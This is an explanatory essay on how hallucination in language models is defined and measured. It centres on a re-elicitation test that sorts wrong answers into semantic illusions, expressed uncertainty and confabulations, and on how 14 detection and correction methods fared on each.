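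Training on a fixed set of examples makes imitation more likely. As with Schulman's "I don't know", the right wording depends on what the model has learned, which changes as training continues. Yona and colleagues recommend tests that alter the network's internal state and check whether the model's reports change accordingly. If a model's hedges stayed the same when its confidence changed, they would be a habit of style, and users could not use them to judge the answer.

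## A strict definition tested by rephrasing the question, October 2026

A model that states a false birthplace without hedging may or may not have the right one stored. If hallucination is defined as confident error, both cases count. In October 2026, Kim and colleagues kept that definition but divided confident errors using a test they call re-elicitation. They repeat the question with new wording, instructions or sampling settings, without adding information, and check whether the right answer ever appears.

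### An audit of 91 papers

Kim and colleagues first looked at how other researchers used the word. They collected the papers about text with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025, and sorted them by definition:

| What the paper calls a hallucination | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| any factual error, however confident | 36 | 40% |
| a confident or plausible error | 32 | 35% |
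| output unfaithful to a supplied text | 19 | 21% |
| output that contradicts itself | 4 | 4% |

None of these categories covers definitions based on the training data. The audit lists *HalluLens* under "any factual error", although Bang and colleagues wanted to separate hallucination from factual error. The range of definitions is therefore probably wider than the table shows.

Many papers also called for new knowledge without checking that the model lacked it. In the paper-by-paper results, 48 papers needed outside knowledge or retraining to correct errors fully, and 41 of these had not tested whether the errors persisted after rephrasing. The 41 include some papers to which such a test didn't apply.

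Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers before telling them about the new definition. Of these, 23 thought hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty, but only 4 said their own work had done so. Nineteen thought it important to classify hallucinations by whether the model lacks a fact or misapplies one it has. At most half chose sensitivity to the prompt, which Kim and colleagues use to tell the two cases apart. The sample is small, and an author can separate hallucination from uncertainty without agreeing that every hallucination is confident.

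### Four labels

The idea behind re-elicitation is older than ChatGPT. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) pointed out that any single prompt gives only a lower bound on what a model knows. BERT, an early language model, wrongly completed "DirectX is developed by" with "Intel" but correctly completed "DirectX is created by" with "Microsoft".

Kim and colleagues turn this into a set of labels. Each label belongs to a question and a particular model, not to a single reply. The test consists of the original prompt and a set of variants, each combining a paraphrase, an instruction and a sampling setting. Every reply is either right, uncertain or a committed wrong answer. The first of these rules that fits gives the label:

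1. No hallucination: the reply to the original prompt is right.
2. Semantic illusion: that reply is not right, but the reply to at least one variant is.
3. Expressed uncertainty: no reply is right, and at least one expresses uncertainty.
4. Confabulation: every reply is a committed wrong answer.

In symbols, with c standing for any prompt in the test, including the original:

semantic illusion: ∃c such that the reply to c is right

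expressed uncertainty: ∀c the reply is not right, and ∃c such that the reply is uncertain

confabulation: ∀c the reply is neither right nor uncertain

Under the strict definition, only semantic illusions and confabulations count as hallucinations. If a semantic illusion shows that the model can reach the fact, changing the prompt may be enough to correct the error. Kim and colleagues expect that correcting a confabulation will require outside knowledge or more training.

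The name "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. The comparison is loose because the Moses question contains a mistake that people overlook, but a factual question can produce a semantic illusion even when it contains no mistake.

### Three questions labelled

Suppose a model answers three questions about the poet from Leeds, whose second book came out in 1962 from an invented firm called Calder Press. The test has four variants:

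| Prompt | Birthplace (Leeds) | Year (1962) | Publisher (Calder Press) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | Hull | 1972 | Aire Books |
| First paraphrase | Hull | 1965 | Aire Books |
| Second paraphrase | Leeds | 1972 | Aire Books |
| Instruction that allows "I don't know" | Hull | I don't know | Aire Books |
| Higher temperature | York | 1968 | Dale House |
| Label | semantic illusion | expressed uncertainty | confabulation |

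None of the original replies is right, so all three questions need a further label. The second paraphrase of the birthplace question produces the right answer, "Leeds", so that error is a semantic illusion regardless of the other replies. No prompt produces the right year, but one produces "I don't know", so that question is labelled expressed uncertainty. The model never names the right publisher and never hedges, so that error is a confabulation. Its wrong answer changed once, which doesn't affect the label here, although a change of answer is central to what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulation.

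The label can fail to match what a user sees. Someone who asks only the original question about the year gets the false answer "1972" with no sign of doubt. The rules don't count this as a hallucination, because the model expressed doubt under a different instruction. But if a model replies "I don't know" to the original question and answers a paraphrase correctly, the rules count this as a semantic illusion, and therefore a hallucination, even though the user saw an honest refusal.

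Both results conflict with Kim and colleagues' reason for the definition, which is that a confident error is more dangerous because it doesn't reveal that the model may be wrong. They could avoid this by judging confidence from the original reply alone and using the variants only to test whether the model can produce the fact.

The rules also don't count errors that appear only in the variants, so under them a model that answers the original question correctly and every paraphrase wrongly has not hallucinated. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) studies this opposite case and treats it as a sign that a model may have learned the fact but can't state it reliably.

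### Thirty paraphrases, up to four instructions and five settings

Kim and colleagues took questions with short, unambiguous answers from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, and labelled them for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The models had no documents or web search. For each question the test used:

- 30 paraphrases, which the researchers produced with AI and checked for changes of meaning and for hints
- three instructions that asked for the answer only, to which a second version of the test added one that allowed "I don't know"
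- five sampling settings, one of which always picks the most probable token, while the others combine a temperature of 0.2 or 0.7 with a rule that limits the draw to the tokens making up the top 80% or 95% of the probability

The full grid therefore has 450 combinations with three instructions and 600 with four. To find out whether fewer paraphrases would be enough, Kim and colleagues drew subsets of the 30. Labels from about ten paraphrases agreed well with those from the full set, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). The agreement curves looked similar for three other models. Labels were also fairly stable when the sampling setting changed. Llama's labels agreed 85% of the time, even though its replies were identical in wording only 34% of the time.

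Kim and colleagues therefore recommend using about ten paraphrases and either choosing the most probable tokens or sampling at a low temperature. They also ask researchers to publish the curve showing how labels stabilize as the number of paraphrases increases.

A larger test can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion, because one more prompt may produce the right answer. It can never do the reverse, because a right answer that has already appeared can't be taken back. Kim and colleagues conclude that the rate of confabulation is an upper bound on the share of inaccessible knowledge. Their own results show that this needs a correction. These are the shares of each label among questions the models did not answer correctly at first, with ten paraphrases:

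| Instructions used in the test | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| three that ask for the answer only | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| the same three, and one that allows "I don't know" | 4% | 64% | 32% |

In the second version, only 4% of the questions led to confabulations, but the models never gave the right answer to another 32%. The upper bound has to include both groups, so it is 36%.

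The added instruction also reduced the share of hallucinations from 98% to 68%. The models' replies to the original questions are the same in both versions, so they did not cause the drop. Hallucination rates from two papers are therefore comparable under this definition only if both papers used the same instructions.

The first version also makes confidence hard to judge. A model told to output only the answer has little room to hedge, so an unhedged answer is weak evidence of confidence. Kim and colleagues also asked for a confidence score between 0% and 100%, but found that models gave high scores to wrong answers and scores near zero only when they declined to answer. They describe replies such as "I am not sure but maybe" as uncertain, yet their formal definitions mention only explicit refusals and a score of zero. Under those definitions, a wrong answer given with 10% confidence could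 be a confabulation.

### How 14 methods fared

The labels are useful if they predict which remedies work. Kim and colleagues tested 14 published methods for detecting hallucinations, correcting them, or both. The methods saw only the original questions, not the variants or the labels. These are the average results for the methods that rely on a measure of uncertainty:

| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
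|---|---|---|---|
| Errors missed, answer-only labels | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Errors missed, labels with "I don't know" allowed | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |
| Flagged errors corrected, answer-only labels | 3.9% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| Flagged errors corrected, labels with "I don't know" allowed | 2.2% | 30.4% | 0.4% |

The methods were best at finding expressed uncertainty, which isn't hallucination under this definition. A developer could therefore report good results on a "hallucination" test with a method that mostly finds questions where the model's answer would have expressed uncertainty.

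Confabulations were no harder to find than semantic illusions under the answer-only labels. They became harder to find under the other labels, because most of the original confabulations had moved to a different group. Those that remained were errors the model asserted even when it was free to say "I don't know", and the methods missed half of them on average. But miss rates varied widely between methods, with standard deviations of 21 to 34 percentage points, so these averages are only weak evidence about detection in general.

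The difference in correction is much clearer. Methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged and hardly any of the confabulations. The exceptions were methods that supply outside knowledge, which corrected about 20% of the confabulations they flagged. These methods still did better on semantic illusions, even though outside knowledge should help most when the model lacks the fact. Kim and colleagues suggest that the added material often didn't contain the missing fact.

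The best type of method depended on the type of error. Methods that look for doubt in the model's wording were best at finding expressed uncertainty and worst at finding confabulations. Methods that compare several answers corrected the most semantic illusions among the methods based on uncertainty. Methods that use hidden states found the most confabulations, which fits the evidence that a network can contain information that doesn't appear in its output. But each group had only two to four methods, and some methods were in more than one.

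The gap in correction may be built into the labels, because a semantic illusion is by definition an error that goes away under some harmless change, and a correction method is another change. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods had no access to the paraphrases, and that the gap also appears for methods that use no paraphrasing. This answers the objection, but it doesn't show that errors with the two labels have different causes. The same gap would appear if the questions differed only in how likely the model was to give the right answer on any attempt.

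### Lucky guesses

One right answer is enough to make an error a semantic illusion, so a lucky guess can pass for knowledge. If a model has a probability p of guessing correctly on each try, and the tries are independent, then over n tries:

P(at least one right answer) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At p = 5%, ten tries give 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and thirty give about 79%. The result depends heavily on how easy the answer is to guess:

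| Chance per try | Ten tries | Thirty tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% |
| 15% | 80% | 99% |

For the median real semantic illusion, Gemma answered about five of the 30 variants correctly (17%) and Llama about four (13%). A model with a 5% chance of guessing right would average 1.5 right answers in 30 independent tries, and would get four or more only about 6% of the time. Guessing at that rate therefore doesn't explain the typical semantic illusion, but it could explain many of those below the median, where one or two right answers were enough for the label.

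A 15% chance would explain the median as well, since it gives 4.5 right answers on average. That chance is high for a person's name but not for every kind of question. In the data Jiang and colleagues used, a program that always gave the most common answer for each type of question was right 22% of the time, partly because more than half of the answers about people's native languages were French.

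The tries are also not independent, because similar prompts tend to produce the same guess. A model that tends to answer "Leeds" whenever a question mentions a northern poet may give that answer under many paraphrases without knowing anything about this poet. After a wrong guess, a later hit is less likely than the formula implies. A lucky guess can recur across several paraphrases, so several hits are weaker evidence of knowledge than they seem.

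Kim and colleagues don't correct for guessing. They check only that the paraphrases give nothing away, by comparing the probability of the right answer A after a paraphrase V with its probability after the original question Q:

ΔI = log P(A | V) − log P(A | Q)

The ΔI values centred on zero for both semantic illusions and confabulations, so the paraphrases were not generally hints. But ΔI is also zero if the model gives "Leeds" a probability of 5% after both wordings, and sampling from those probabilities would still produce "Leeds" 5% of the time.

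*Keep Guessing?* (Yona, Honovich and colleagues, 2024) measured guessing more directly. It compared models' repeated answers to factual questions with a list of the most common answers to questions of the same type, chosen without regard to the particular question. The list contained the right answer more often than the models' answers did, but only with many attempts and with the advantage of never repeating an answer. Even so, the result shows that one correct answer can mean little when there are few likely answers.

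Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models*, provide some evidence on the other side. They also separated facts a model can state under some wording from those it can't state under any, but their formal definition requires the right answer's probability to exceed a threshold of at least 50%. In a simpler comparison, they gave Llama 2 credit for a fact if it answered any of the available wordings correctly. This raised its score to 55%, from 34% with one random wording. When they did the same with false statements, like those in a test whose answers had been swapped, the score rose only from 1.3% to 3.3%.

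This suggests that most of the extra right answers came from knowledge. The control probably understates guessing, though, because a model is less likely to give the false answer when it knows the true one. A closer control for Kim and colleagues' test would count how often a plausible wrong answer turns up. If "York" appears as often as "Leeds" across the 30 paraphrases, "Leeds" is poor evidence that the model knows the birthplace.

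Repetition may also account for many of the correct answers attributed to rephrasing in the test. Sok and colleagues let Llama 3.1 8B reason before answering and sampled 16 answers to each question without changing its wording. At least one answer was right for 59% of the questions the model had first got wrong. That is close to the 62% that Kim and colleagues label semantic illusions, although the questions were different. The result also suggests that some confabulations would be classed as semantic illusions if the test let models reason first, since Kim and colleagues instruct them to give only short answers.

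*Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) similarly separates "randomness", where a model's answer changes with the prompt, from "prompt-agnostic errors", where the error persists. Some answers may change because of the question itself, and these changes are weak evidence of what the model has stored. On TruthfulQA, Llama 3 8B switched answers mostly when a question needed clarification or had an unusual official answer, such as "I have no comment".

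A higher threshold would reduce the effect of luck. Calderon and colleagues require a majority of right answers on every wording and in both directions, so they would not say a model knows a fact it gets right 17% of the time. But a higher threshold would also exclude the facts re-elicitation is supposed to find, which a model has stored but can state only under a few wordings.

### What a confabulation is unfaithful to

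A semantic illusion is a good example of unfaithfulness to accessible knowledge, provided the right answer wasn't a guess. The model can produce "Leeds" without help, and its answer "Hull" conflicts with that. A confabulation is different because the test found no knowledge that the answer could conflict with.

The test also looks only for right answers, and an outside answer key determines what is right. It can therefore detect true information that a model has learned, but not false information. Four invented cases show the effect:

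| Replies to the variants | Reply to the original question | Label | Conflict with what the model can retrieve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| sometimes Leeds, sometimes Hull | Hull | semantic illusion | yes |
| always Bradford, learned from a mistaken note | Bradford | confabulation | no |
| always Bradford, learned from a mistaken note | Leeds, by chance | no hallucination | yes |
| a different wrong town each time | Hull | confabulation | no, because it can retrieve nothing |

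A model that learned "Bradford" and answers "Bradford" is faithful to what it learned, but it is said to be hallucinating, just like a model that makes up a new town each time. If the first model gives the correct answer, "Leeds", by chance, the test does not count this as a hallucination, even though the model has departed from what it learned. The definition is therefore still about factual error, and accessible knowledge only determines which kind of hallucination an error is.

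Errors in the answer key matter for the same reason. If the key is wrong, a model that gives the true answer every time looks like a persistent confabulator. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) cleaned up SimpleQA, one of Kim and colleagues' two sources of questions, and removed 101 of the 1,218 questions that remained while reconciling conflicting sources. Kim and colleagues removed ambiguous answers first, which should catch some of these questions but not those where the key's answer is clear but wrong. The test also needs a known answer, so a chatbot can't use it to decide whether to search the web for a new question.

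A confabulation also doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact. Gekhman and colleagues found that a probe sometimes ranked the right answer first even when the model never gave it. Kim and colleagues accept this, and say only that the knowledge is probably absent or inaccessible.

Confabulations can still count as a kind of unfaithfulness if a faithful claim must be supported, rather than just not contradicted. The older definitions covered claims that the source didn't support as well as claims that it contradicted. A model that can retrieve nothing about the poet's birthplace has no support for "Hull", but by stating it flatly, the model suggests to the reader that it does. On this view, the answer misrepresents what the model knows.

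This argument is stronger if the network's internal state reflects that lack. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) reports patterns in models' hidden states that indicate whether the model has information about a person or thing. Changing these patterns could make a chat model refuse a question or invent an answer.

Kim and colleagues' results suggest the same thing. When one instruction allowed "I don't know", confabulations fell from 36% to 4% of the questions, so the models could have expressed doubt in most of the cases where they confabulated. But the figures cover only questions that the models had failed to answer correctly at first. A model that said "I don't know" indiscriminately would produce the same drop. Ruling this out would require checking how often the instruction made the models decline questions they could answer.

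The argument from support covers the invented towns but not "Bradford", which has support in what the model learned. Checking whether the model repeats the same wrong answer would separate some of these cases, since a model that learned "Bradford" should keep giving it. But a model can also repeat an unsupported guess, so when the wrong answers agree, only a search of the training data could show whether the answer came from there.
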